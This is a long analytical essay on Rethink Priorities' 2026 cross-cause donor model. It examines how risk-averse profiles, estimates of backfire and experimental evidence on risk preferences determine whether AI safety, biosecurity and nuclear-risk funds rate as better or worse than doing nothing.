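| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | – |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 | – |

The catastrophic-risk scores are so large because the model counts all future generations. GiveWell's results vary much less, so discounting the best of them lowers its score by only about 1%.

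Upside Skeptical takes an average after removing most of the value of the best results, so a project can get a negative score even when its most likely outcome isn't harmful. The speculative project gets a negative score, although its most likely outcome is no effect. The walkthrough is therefore wrong to say that the negative scores mean the most likely outcome is slightly harmful.

The limits on R come from how Upside Skeptical treats harm. Benefits left after the discount can only raise a fund's score, so a fund with a negative score must have an expected harm at least as large as the score's magnitude, after a 2% correction for the average weight. The AI fund's expected harm is therefore at least 2.65 × 10³¹. Its net expected value is only 1.10 × 10³⁰, so its expected good is at most 4% larger than its expected harm.

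If the AI fund's expected good were about 4% lower, a risk-neutral donor would also rate it worse than doing nothing. Even the long-term risky project from 2023 had a better ratio, about 1.8.

The same limits help to determine the signs under the other profiles. The AI fund's R is far below 5, so the fund must be negative under Downside Critical. It must also be negative under WLU at every strength, since any project with an R below 3 is negative under the published formula. The biosecurity and nuclear funds pass Downside Critical if their R is above 5, but we can't work out from the two scores whether it is. With around 10³² years of life at stake and a c of 0.05, the low setting from 2023, WLU counts each year lost about 80 times as much as each year saved, which would make all three funds negative. They would also be negative under the Combined profile, because it adds a heavier penalty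 for harm to scores that are already below zero.

| Risk profile | AI safety | Nuclear weapons | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Upside Skeptical | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Downside Critical | Negative | Positive only if R is above 5 | Positive only if R is above 5 |
| WLU, c = 0.05 | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Combined | Negative | Negative | Negative |

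The first two rows come from the published scores, and the others follow from the formulas. All depend on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how often each kind of work fails or backfires.

### How a change of profile moves money

The risk-neutral donor in the walkthrough gives all of a $10 million budget to biosecurity. With $100 million, she gives $60 million to biosecurity and $40 million to nuclear safety. She splits the larger budget because of diminishing returns. Each fund's best opportunities get money first, so each further dollar does less good, and the better option alternates between the two funds.

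If she switches to Upside Skeptical and keeps everything else the same, including the moral weights, time weights and simulations, all $10 million goes to GiveWell.

Suppose a donor is unsure which profile is right, and gives Upside Skeptical 80% credence and Neutral 20%. The simplest way to combine them is to divide the budget between the profiles in those proportions and spend each share on the fund that scores highest under that profile. Rethink Priorities calls this credence-weighted aggregation. In this example, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million.

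This is why a negative score under one profile does not remove a fund. The score keeps the sceptical worldview's share of the budget out of the fund, but the other worldviews' shares can still go to it. The size of the negative score also makes no difference, so if biosecurity scored zero under Upside Skeptical instead of −5.18 × 10²⁹, the allocation would be the same. The method therefore treats a net negative project the same as one that is merely a poor use of money.

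Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, keeps that distinction. It averages each fund's scores across the worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. In the same example, biosecurity gets all $10 million. The walkthrough says this is because the risk-neutral scores are too large for the sceptical ones to matter. That is true of GiveWell's sceptical score, but biosecurity's is also very large and lowers the fund's average by almost a fifth. If the donor's credence in Neutral were below about 4.4%, biosecurity's average would be negative and GiveWell would get everything.

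The AI fund does much worse under this method. Its loss under Upside Skeptical is about 25 times as large as its gain under Neutral, so its average is negative unless the donor has more than 96% credence in Neutral. If a method adds up scores instead of dividing the budget, a negative score under one profile can exclude a fund.

The launch version of the model combined up to nine such methods, including some that treat the worldviews as negotiating parties. It ran each method separately and took a weighted average of the resulting allocations. If the donor in the example split her confidence equally between the two methods above, biosecurity would get $6 million and GiveWell $4 million. A fund gets money if any method with positive weight allocates some to it.

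The walkthrough's last case includes animals. It gives 45% credence to a human-focused, risk-neutral worldview, 40% to an animal welfare worldview and 15% to a worldview focused on GiveWell. The second and third are both upside-sceptical. Out of $100 million, animal welfare gets $40 million, biosecurity $27 million, nuclear safety $18 million and GiveWell $15 million. The catastrophic-risk funds together get $45 million, exactly the risk-neutral worldview's share of the budget. The AI fund gets nothing in any of the worked cases.

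### A small weight on the distant future

On the day of the launch, the commenter Clara Torres Latorre asked whether the results depend heavily on giving effects more than 500 years away some weight instead of none. Duffy replied that they can, since most of the expected value of preventing extinction lies in that period. But she added that giving the period some weight doesn't automatically mean the whole budget goes to catastrophic-risk funds. A highly risk-averse donor who gives it a weight of just 1% might avoid some of these funds, because permanent harm to the long-run future would count for so much.

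A 1% weight is enough because the numbers are so large. In the walkthrough, the weight on this period is 10%, and the biosecurity fund scores −5.18 × 10²⁹ under Upside Skeptical. Cutting the weight to 1% brings the score to about −5 × 10²⁸, a loss still vastly larger than GiveWell's benefit of 20,000. The score stays negative because the weight multiplies benefits and harms alike. A donor would have to cut the weight to around 4 in 10²⁷ to make the loss as small as GiveWell's benefit.

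Giving the distant future less weight therefore doesn't prevent a negative rating unless the weight is zero or almost zero. Five of the 14 launch worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Rethink Priorities calls them "clueless" because they assume we can't predict such distant effects. Under these worldviews, the catastrophic-risk funds' ratings depend only on lives saved or lost within a century, so possible harms and benefits to later generations don't count.

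### The allocation and the first grants

Rethink Priorities set its launch allocation on 18 May 2026, assuming a total budget of $200 million. According to comments on the launch post, animal welfare's share was 46%, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. In August, a commenter objected that animal welfare was getting 2.5 times as much as human welfare. If both figures describe the same allocation, global health gets about 18% and catastrophic risks about 36%.

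According to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* page, the split among the three catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the rest of the allocation because it depends on very uncertain assumptions about how much each danger contributes to extinction risk.

Webster announced in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round of grants distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. If the shares hadn't changed since launch, about $250,000 of that went to catastrophic-risk work.

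This is far below the $200 million that the model assumes, and a donor with only $700,000 would hardly need to worry about diminishing returns. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that each gift counts as part of a "megadonor", so the fund divides small sums the same way as large ones. Rethink Priorities has thus chosen, for its own purposes, to evaluate everything that like-minded people give rather than a single donation.

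### Objections and replies

Chris Leong, another commenter, doubted that so much money should go to ordinary animal welfare work when AI might soon transform the world. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already cuts the value of work outside AI safety by 40%. He chose this figure after informally asking several people, and called it an approximation. But he said that even a 90% cut would not send much more money to AI safety, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, since the cut would also apply to biosecurity and nuclear work.

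Davis attributes this partly to attitudes to risk, since a donor needs a certain attitude to back long shots. The published scores support him, because worldviews that score the AI fund below zero would not fund it even if other funds, such as GiveWell, were less effective than the model assumes. Laura Duffy has conceded that this is quite possible for GiveWell, because the model used the average value of its 2025 grants instead of the value of additional ones.

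Vasco Grilo argued that the model makes animal welfare work look too safe. Getting hens out of cages changes how much feed they need, and therefore how much farmland is needed to grow it, which affects ants and termites in the soil. He estimates that these effects are much larger than the effects on the hens, but has little idea whether they are good or bad. If he is right, a donor who is sufficiently averse to causing harm should rate cage-free campaigns worse than doing nothing.

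Duffy replied that Rethink Priorities has no way yet to estimate side effects such as those on soil animals consistently for every kind of project. Grilo pointed out that the model does include effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. Duffy answered that researchers already have ways of modelling extinction risk and at least agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effects on soil animals are good or bad.

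Her reply explains why averting extinction gets a positive value in the model, but a donor also needs to know whether a project makes extinction more or less likely. For the AI fund, the model's estimates of good and harm are within about 4% of each other. A donor who leaves out soil animals because the direction of the effect is unclear has a similar reason to doubt the AI fund.

Michael St Jules agreed with Grilo that many difference-making views would rate most projects worse than doing nothing if they counted effects on invertebrates. He suggested a version that discounts both extreme benefits and extreme harms. This would also change the ratings of projects to reduce extinction risk. Upside Skeptical values the speculative project at −1,000 lives because it discounts the top 2.5% of results but not the bottom 2.5%. If it applied the same discount to both, the project would be worth about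 +270 lives.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* calls the 97.5% threshold for the discount a judgment call and says that a different one would have produced different results. The speculative project would be better than doing nothing if the discount began just above the 98th percentile and fell at the same rate. If it began at the 99th, the project would be worth about 5,000 lives.

By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had changed the model to separate distrust of extreme estimates from attitude to risk within each worldview. A donor can now be sceptical of optimistic simulations without being risk-averse, or the reverse. This is an improvement because better data on what grants achieve might persuade a sceptic that the best simulations are realistic, but would not change how much she minds causing harm. The new version also uses six aggregation methods instead of nine, and can apply a discount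 in each worldview to long-term effects that may fade or whose direction is unclear.

The model still accounts for diminishing returns by shrinking a fund's score on a fixed schedule as the fund receives more money, whether the extra grants are less likely to work or more likely to backfire. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people with different attitudes to risk would treat these cases differently. If additional grants are mainly more likely to backfire, a fund could be better than doing nothing at $10 million and worse at $100 million. The model can't represent this change, because shrinking a positive score never makes it negative. When it launched the fund, Rethink Priorities promised a detailed analysis of how sensitive the allocation is to its assumptions, and it was still preparing one in November.

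## Estimates of failure and backfire

Whether a project is worse than doing nothing depends mostly on its benefit-to-harm ratio, R, and to a lesser extent on its chance of averting a catastrophe. Nobody can measure either directly, because nobody can observe whether a project averted an extinction. The estimates in use are researchers' judgements. The weakest are those of how often and how badly projects backfire, which determine R.

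### Placeholder values for an AI project

The speculative project's figures are placeholders for an AI misalignment "megaproject" in the 2023 cross-cause model. They assume a 97.3% chance of no effect, 70 to 30 odds that any effect is good, and backfires 30% as large as the benefits. One of the model's developers at Rethink Priorities said people should take all its default assumptions lightly, because the team had focused on building a general tool and had not tried to refine its own assumptions or agree on them.

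A commenter asked why the megaproject was more likely to fail than a small AI project in the same model. He expected a large project to be less likely to have no effect, and more likely both to succeed and to backfire. The developer agreed with his reasoning and said the team would probably update some of the examples.

The team's general reason for including backfires was that some kinds of project that might reduce a risk might also raise it. It gave AI work a "nontrivial" chance of backfiring. That is a reason to set the share of harmful effects above zero, but not to choose 30% over 10% or 50%. With the other settings unchanged, R would be 30 at 10% and 3.3 at 50%.

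Few projects have exactly no effect, so we could instead assume that the megaproject always changes the risk, with the same 70 to 30 odds, but that each change is 37 times smaller. The expected value would stay the same, but the EDM threshold would rise to 4.1, as it did when we treated the 2.7% as a known chance. We can't tell from the placeholder which description is closer to the truth.

Even with the inputs fixed, it is hard to determine from the model whether a project's expected value is positive or negative. Rethink Priorities found that with 150,000 simulations and a long future, the result switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of simulations. This happens because averted extinctions are so rare in the simulations. The speculative project has a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, so about 86% of runs with 150,000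 simulations would include no averted extinctions.

The model also draws each input independently, which may hide a much bigger problem. Its developers warn that the expected value of the work could be massively negative if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity colonises space quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the future is a thousand times larger than it would otherwise be, and that the speculative project's effects are good only 20% of the time in those vast futures and about 76% of the time in the rest. The effects are still good 70% of the time overall. But most of the value at stake is in the vast futures, so R falls from 7.8 to 0.86, and even a risk-neutral donor should do nothing. The developers knew of no particular reason to expect such a correlation, but noted that few people had looked for one.

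### How close Duffy's scenarios are to zero

Duffy's Rethink Priorities study of the next few generations covers a wider range of assumptions. The table compares its twelve scenarios with the AI placeholder. The last column shows what R would be if backfires were as large as successes.

| Estimate | No effect | Lowers the risk | Raises the risk | R | R with equal-sized backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
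| AI placeholder | 97.3% | 1.89% | 0.81% | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Scenarios 3, 5 and 8 | 10% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Scenarios 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 32 | 9 |

Before we apply any risk aversion, the expected good exceeds the expected harm in every scenario. The expected harm cancels a third of the expected good in the first group, a little under a quarter in the second, and only 3% in the third.

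But most of the expected value of the seven scenarios in the first two groups comes from assuming that backfires are smaller than successes. An effect in these scenarios has only a 55% chance of being good, so if backfires were as large as successes, the expected value would fall by about three-quarters. If they were 22% larger, it would be zero. Smaller backfires are plausible for a project that can at worst waste a few years of other people's effort, but less so for one that handles dangerous viruses.

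Duffy also rated each scenario's plausibility by assigning points for favourable assumptions. A high chance of having an effect, a high chance that the effect is good, and milder backfires each add one point, while larger successes add up to eight. She calls scenarios with no more than one point "extremely plausible and conservative" and those with six or more implausible. Scenarios 1 and 2, the only ones in the top category, are therefore among those with the lowest R. Raising the chance of a good effect from 55% to 90% adds one point, and so does doubling the size of a success. The first change raises R from 4.3 to 32, while the second doesn't affect it. The labels reflect how generous a scenario's assumptions are, not how often real projects backfire.

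### How much risk a billion dollars removes

Researchers have done more to estimate how much risk a successful project removes. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk based partly on Duffy's study, Clatterbuck (2024) reports that existential risk researchers typically estimate in surveys that an effective project removes 0.1 to 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion. The expected reductions in scenarios 1 to 9 (about 0.15 to 7.2 basis points) fall within this range, but those in scenarios 10 to 12 (55 to 567) are far above it. If the range describes only successful projects, scenario 9 is also too optimistic, because its successes remove 50 to 150 basis points and only its high failure rate brings the average down to 6.9.

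Duffy cites an estimate from Eli Lifland that falls in the upper part of the same range. Lifland estimated that saving a life in the near term by reducing catastrophic risks costs $125 to $1,250. With eight billion people alive, a reduction of one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so his figures correspond to between 1 and 10 basis points per $1 billion.

An older assumption implies much less risk reduction per dollar. *The person affecting value of existential risk reduction* uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that spending $1 billion a year could cut the risk by a hundredth of its size. The essay assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, so $100 billion over the century would lower it to 0.99%. That is 0.01 basis points per $1 billion, a tenth of the bottom of Clatterbuck's range. Part of the gap comes from the low starting risk. If the risk were 10%, the same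 proportional cut would remove 0.1 basis points per $1 billion.

The thousandfold difference between these figures matters less to a difference-making donor than it might seem. Under DMREU, a project that is a thousand times less likely to avert extinction has only a somewhat lower threshold if R stays the same. Clatterbuck says that projects expected to remove a great deal of risk can withstand a low chance of success and a decent chance of backfire. That is true when we compare them with malaria nets. But if a larger project's backfires grow in proportion to its successes, R stays the same, and if R is below 1, making the project larger only increases the harm.

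Further spending may also improve safety less without doing less harm. A commenter on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* guesses that the returns to further spending are 10 to 100 times lower than those to the first $1 billion. If the good and bad effects shrink by the same factor, R is unchanged. If only the good effects shrink, a tenfold reduction would lower the speculative project's R to 0.78 and the cautious project's to 9. This could happen if the first funders have already paid for the best ideas but a careless grantee can still do as much damage.

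### The basis for the 2026 estimates

The 2026 donor model covers real funds, and its published scores imply that R is at most about 1.04 for the AI fund and 23 for the biosecurity and nuclear funds. Many combinations of assumptions are consistent with these limits. If backfires are as large as successes, at most 51% of the AI fund's effects are good, compared with 96% for each of the other two funds. If backfires are 30% as large, these maximums fall to 24% and 87%. These percentages assume that backfires are no more common when more is at stake. The limits on R don't show how often a fund has no effect.

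When Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, it said that it asks funds for data where it can and otherwise makes its own estimates from existing research and expert views. Its methodology describes many of the inputs as best guesses informed by experts in its network, and lists how much a project can reduce extinction risk among the uncertain ones. Rethink Priorities also adjusts the estimates so that funds don't look worse for being frank about their weaknesses, which it acknowledges takes subjective judgement. This adjustment could matter a lot for estimates of backfire, because a fund that reports one harmful grant in ten may be more dangerous than a fund that reports none, or may just have looked harder for harm.

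The AI placeholder from 2023 has an R of 7.8, at least seven times the limit for the AI fund in 2026. The two numbers need not agree, since the first describes a hypothetical megaproject and the second a real fund, but a donor's view of AI safety work would be very different depending on which one they relied on. Under the threshold formula, an R of 1.04 makes a project net negative for almost anyone with any difference-making risk aversion.

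In the comments on the launch post, a critic of the fund named Nick observed that people hotly debate whether those who have worked on AI risk have so far done good or harm. If informed people disagree about whether past work helped or hurt, estimates for future grants can hardly be precise.

The model also leaves out harm to other projects. Rethink Priorities notes that a single bad action in policy work can damage the prospects of related projects, and it thinks this concern may be greatest for AI, where several groups try to influence the same governments. If the speculative project also reduced the expected value of ten similar projects by just 2% each, its R would fall from 7.8 to 3.3.

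### Masks, vaccines and virus hunting

General estimates for "AI safety" or "biosecurity" hide large differences between projects. Clatterbuck compares three kinds of biosecurity work but warns that her comparison is speculative.

She considers personal protective equipment and air filtration the safest. Their expected value may be fairly low, but she finds it hard to see how they could make an extinction-level pandemic more likely. Technology for rapidly deploying new mRNA vaccines has a moderate to high expected value, and she credits these vaccines with saving tens of millions of people during the COVID-19 pandemic. But it carries some risk because it might also make viruses easier to engineer. Virus hunting, in which researchers look for or create viruses that could cause the next great pandemic, might allow people to prepare vaccines in advance. Its expected value could be huge, but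 it could also do huge damage if the information reached people who would misuse it.

Projects tend to be safer when they make a small change to a system people already understand. Clatterbuck says she can guess what will happen if she gives a hospital protective equipment, but not if she changes American democracy. She also considers geoengineering and ecosystem engineering less predictable. The risk also depends on how people will respond. A law meant to prevent nuclear war could make war more likely because of how other governments react.

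Safer projects also tend to do good even if no extinction threat arrives. Masks and clean air prevent ordinary infections, and this can matter more to a difference-making donor than a better R. A donor who squares her probabilities rates the cautious project at about −220 lives. If the project were also certain to save 250 people from ordinary diseases, that benefit would be added in full to every outcome. She would then rate the project at about +30, even though 250 lives is only about 2.5% of its original expected value.

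Clatterbuck's ranking for AI is even more tentative. Governance and evaluations seem fairly safe to her, a pause in development a little riskier because it might let malicious actors get ahead, and building new systems that can act on their own the riskiest. Her own criteria make it hard to be confident that the first category is safe, since governance depends on how companies and governments respond. She assigns no probabilities in either field, so her ranking can help a donor choose between projects but can't establish that any of them has an R of 10 or 100.

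### What funders screen for

A funder can raise R by rejecting dangerous proposals. EA Funds, a platform that makes grants in several cause areas, distinguishes grants that may achieve little from grants that may cause significant harm. Its grantmakers aim to avoid the second kind altogether, and its risk categories describe the first, so a "low-risk" label refers to the chance that a donor's money will achieve little. Founders Pledge lists avoiding harm and information hazards (knowledge that could help someone do damage) among the factors it considers in evaluating grants. In October 2026 it listed a grant for dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons, with working groups in Geneva and tabletop exercises. By Clatterbuck's criteria, the results of such a project are harder to predict than those of a shipment of masks, because they depend on how officials and experts respond.

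Screening helps only to the extent that funders can recognise harmful projects in advance. If screening removed half of the harm and a tenth of the good from a funder's pool of proposals, an R of 7.8 would rise to 14. If the funder could not tell harmful proposals from good ones, R would stay at 7.8 however many it rejected. A funder's policy of avoiding harm is not evidence of how well it can recognise harmful projects.

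### Evidence that would change R

The next table starts from the speculative project and changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the DMREU threshold as a chance of saving 1,000 people.

| Assumption | R | Chance demanded at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 7.8 | 1.8% |
| Chance of no effect falls from 97.3% to 90% | 7.8 | 1.8% |
| Successes and backfires are ten times as large | 7.8 | 1.9% |
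| 90% of effects are good, instead of 70% | 30 | 2.4% |
| Backfires are 3% as large as successes, instead of 30% | 78 | 2.9% |
| Backfires are as large as successes | 2.3 | 1.3% |

Better estimates of how much risk a project removes, or how often it achieves nothing, would barely affect this donor's decision. Evidence about the relative size of backfires could affect it most, because the plausible values cover the widest range. A study of past projects could compare the damage done by the worst with the good done by the best, using observable results such as whether a law passed, whether other laboratories adopted a safety practice, or whether anyone misused published research. These results are only loosely related to extinction, but an estimate based on them would be better than a guess.

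The same study could estimate how often projects do harm, although showing that backfires are rare would take many cases. For a project with a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, a donor who demands a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people needs an R of about 100. If backfires are 30% as large as successes, at most 1 in 31 effects can be harmful. To be 95% confident of that, researchers would need to examine 92 independent projects that had some effect and find no backfires. If they found one, they would need to examine more projects. Projects that share a strategy or theory would not count as independent.

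Case studies of this kind would provide little evidence about whether backfires are more common when the most is at stake. The example of the vast futures shows that this correlation alone can push R below 1, and a record of small projects in ordinary times might not show it at all. Researchers would have to study how each kind of project could go wrong in the futures that contain most of the value, and for the distant future they can rely only on argument.

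## Experiments on how risk-averse people are

Under DMREU, the speculative project is net negative for anyone who would need more than a 1.8% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving ten for certain. Whether that threshold is low depends on how cautious people are. Economists have measured this in hundreds of experiments, mostly with small sums of money. The average participant is cautious about likely gains but takes risks for unlikely ones. The power function r(p) = p^a can't represent this pattern, because any exponent above 1 makes a person cautious at every probability.

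### Attitudes to likely and unlikely gains

For *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) collected 24,000 lottery valuations from 800 participants. In the simplest tasks, participants named the certain payment they considered as good as a given chance of winning $30. The last column of the table gives the risk exponent that would produce the average answer if people valued every dollar equally.

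| Chance of winning $30 | Expected value | Average valuation | Implied exponent (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 | $6.33 | 0.68 |
| 30% | $9 | $8.14 | 1.08 |
| 50% | $15 | $12.74 | 1.24 |
| 70% | $21 | $15.50 | 1.85 |
| 90% | $27 | $20.77 | 3.49 |

The exponent differs from row to row, which wouldn't happen if people used a power function. When the chance of winning is 50%, the average participant looks risk-averse enough to reject the speculative project (threshold 1.14), and when it is 70%, she looks risk-averse enough to reject the cautious project too (threshold 1.31). At 10% she is risk-seeking and would fund both. So whether 1.14 is a low threshold depends on which probabilities we mean.

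The same pattern appears in a much larger body of evidence. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. They describe the results with a weighting function that turns a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Here γ measures how sharply a person distinguishes between probabilities, and δ measures general optimism about gains. Both are 1 for someone who takes probabilities at face value. The averages were 0.68 for γ and 0.98 for δ, so the typical participant is neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall, but treats a 1% chance of winning as about 4% and a 99% chance as about 96%. Plotted against the actual probabilities, these weights form an inverse S.

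Only 10 of the 812 estimates used the power function. Together with one estimate from a similar function, they gave a δ about 0.64 lower than the others, after adjusting for differences between studies. Under the power function δ is 1/a, so this suggests an exponent of roughly 3, which is high enough to reject both projects easily. But a power function has to describe caution at high probabilities and risk-seeking at low ones with a single number, so we can learn little about long shots from these few estimates.

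The inverse S is open to dispute. *Unusual Estimates of Probability Weighting Functions* (2023) inferred the weights from choices between pairs of lotteries, without assuming a formula, and the results contradicted the usual shape. Imai and colleagues could explain only about a fifth of the variation in γ between studies, and the best predictor was how researchers asked the question.

Another large experiment casts doubt on the power function for a different reason. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 people and found that on average they preferred a lottery between a sure payment and a gamble to either one alone. Someone with an exponent above 1 never prefers such a mixture. This dislike of mixtures led a thousand DMREU donors to refuse to share the cost of a project that each would have funded alone.

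### The speculative project under an inverse-S function

We can replace p^a in the DMREU formula with the average inverse-S function. When the chance g of averting extinction and the chance b of causing it are both tiny, the weight on averting it is approximately δg^γ and the weight on causing it is approximately b^γ/δ.

The speculative project's one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction then counts as 1 in 12,300, and its 1-in-7.8-million chance of causing extinction counts as 1 in 47,600. With ten billion lives at stake, the project's rating is about +605,000 lives, seventy times its expected value, so it still rates as better than doing nothing.

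The function inflates the chance of harm about twice as much as the chance of success, so the benefit-to-harm ratio falls from 7.8 to an effective 3.9. The power function, by contrast, shrinks the chance of success. If the same future is at stake whether the project succeeds or does harm, this donor approves of any project with an R above about 1.06, however unlikely it is to succeed.

The same conclusion follows from an older function, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. The effective ratio is 2.1 with their median parameter of 0.61, which *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subproportionality and Risk-Tolerance/Risk-Aversion Properties* (Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2025) uses as an illustration.

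The project also stays positive under EDM, at about +27,000 lives. The relevant chances, 1.89% and 0.81%, are much closer to the probabilities used in experiments. But the participants knew their odds, while a donor to the speculative project has to guess them.

### Losses and loss aversion

DMREU ranks all the results together, but prospect theory treats gains and losses separately. It also allows for loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. If we leave the values of the outcomes unchanged, a project's rating is

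w⁺(g)V − λw⁻(b)L,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is the strength of loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing $10 is as bad as gaining $20 is good.

Loss aversion can make a project net negative even for someone who doesn't overweight or underweight probabilities. She rejects the project if her loss aversion coefficient, λ, is greater than the project's ratio, R. For a given R, the chance of success doesn't affect her decision.

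The most widely cited estimate of λ is 2.25, also from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. It came from only 25 graduate students (Healthcare Economist, *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion*, 2024). *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 607 estimates and found an average of just under 2. The next table uses 2.25, which is less favourable to the project.

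| Attitude to risk | Weight on averting extinction | Weight on causing extinction | Effective ratio | Rating (lives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 7.8 million | 7.8 | +8,700 |
| Power function, a = 1.2 | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 6.5 million | 0.4 | −900 |
| Inverse S | 1 in 12,300 | 1 in 47,600 | 3.9 | +605,000 |
| Loss aversion only | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.5 | +7,100 |
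| Inverse S and loss aversion | 1 in 12,300 | 1 in 22,000 | 1.8 | +361,000 |

A donor with ordinary loss aversion who also weights probabilities by the inverse S would still fund the speculative project. She would reject any project with an R below λ^(1/γ), or about 3.3, which rules out Duffy's two risky projects, four of Duffy's twelve scenarios and the AI fund in the 2026 donor model. A donor doesn't have to be unusually cautious to reject these projects.

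So far we have used the same γ for gains and losses. In studies that measured both, γ was higher for losses in 136 cases and higher for gains in 50, which suggests that people inflate small chances of loss somewhat less than small chances of gain. That would help the project, but the size of the difference is unclear, and small differences matter at these odds. The speculative project's effective ratio before loss aversion is 7.5 with the median γ for gains (0.67) and for losses (0.71), but 3.3 with the means (0.73 and 0.71).

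Prospect theory also assumes that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. In the meta-analysis, this effect was slightly weaker for losses. If we apply the average estimates to ten billion lives, losing humanity's future counts about 2.4 times as much as saving it, even before we account for loss aversion. This makes the speculative project net negative, but it becomes positive again if we count in billions of lives instead of single lives. WLU had the same problem with units. A donor who thinks the billionth life matters as much as the first has no reason to discount additional lives in this way.

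### Extrapolating to one in a million

The smallest chance of winning that Farres and colleagues tested was 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the speculative project's chance of averting extinction. On average, participants found a 0.1% chance of $30 as good as a 1% chance of $8.69, so cutting the probability by a factor of ten cut its weight by a factor of only about 3.5. If weights kept shrinking at that rate, equally for gains and losses, the project's effective ratio would be 3.0, or 1.3 after loss aversion. The project would still have positive value, but we have no evidence that the rate stays the same.

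The choice of formula matters even more. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis use a function by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ / δ).

Imai and colleagues note that only extreme probabilities can distinguish Prelec's function from theirs, and that experiments rarely include them. With the same average parameters, a 10% chance counts as 18% under their function and 17% under Prelec's, but a one-in-a-million chance counts as 1 in 12,300 under theirs and about 1 in 440 under Prelec's.

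If we use Prelec's function for both gains and losses, the speculative project's effective ratio is 1.8. Loss aversion of 2.25 reduces it to 0.8, which makes the project net negative. Two formulas that fit the experiments about equally well therefore lead to opposite conclusions. The conclusion is more secure without loss aversion. If a person weights gains and losses with the same function, and the same future is at stake either way, the more likely outcome always gets more weight, and the speculative project is more likely to avert extinction than to cause it.

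### Risk in giving to others

People may treat risks to others differently from risks to themselves. Exley (2016) tested this with Stanford students in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*. Each student first stated how large a donation to the American Red Cross they would value as much as $10 for themselves. The average was $17.30. They then valued lotteries with a 5% to 95% chance of paying out. Some lotteries paid the student the $10, and others paid the charity the donation that student had named.

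When the choice was only about how the charity would receive money, the 57 students in the main analysis treated its risks almost exactly like their own. Their valuations had the same inverse-S shape in both cases, and they showed no special aversion to the chance that a donation would achieve nothing.

This changed when the alternative was money for the participants themselves. A 5% chance that the charity would get nothing lowered the value they placed on the donation by 32%, compared with 8% when their own money was not at stake. They also became more tolerant of risk in lotteries that paid them. Exley concludes that people use risk as an excuse not to give. She found the same behaviour in a smaller study in which the money went to another participant instead of a charity.

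*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated Exley's main experiment with a local children's hospital as the charity. Having to choose between money for the charity and money for themselves lowered the value that the 56 participants placed on risky donations by 4.7 percentage points, about half of Exley's 9.8. The study found no clear increase in participants' tolerance of risk to their own payments.

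A donor who does nothing usually keeps her money, so if she calls an existential risk project too risky to fund, she may be expressing difference-making risk aversion or looking for a reason to keep the money. She could test this by imagining that the money must go either to the project or to nobody. If she would still refuse to fund the project, her reason is probably an aversion to causing harm and not a wish to keep the money.

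Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, studied donations to real organisations that work on existential risks. They recruited a representative sample of 1,506 people in the UK and analysed data from 1,245 of them. Each person could give up to 75 pence to one of two charities. One provided malaria nets, deworming or cash transfers, and the other worked on pandemics, nuclear war or AI risk. Only 36% gave anything, and 85% of those donors chose the charity that provided nets, deworming or cash transfers.

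The study gives little support to the idea that a dislike of long odds explains donors' choices. In separate tasks, 84% of participants were risk-averse with their own money and 34% were ambiguity-averse, but neither attitude predicted which charity they chose. Their choices were much more closely related to their beliefs about impact. People who gave to the riskier charities tended to think those charities did more good.

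Participants also seemed to see the existential risk charities as moderately uncertain, rather than as having only a tiny chance of success. A separate group rated how likely each charity was to succeed on a scale from 0 to 10. The existential risk charities averaged a little over 4, compared with about 6 to 7 for the others, though these ratings aren't probabilities. In a later task, each participant saw a single charity, and 23% of those offered an existential risk charity gave to it. The rest did not necessarily think it was worse than nothing, since they may have preferred to keep the money.

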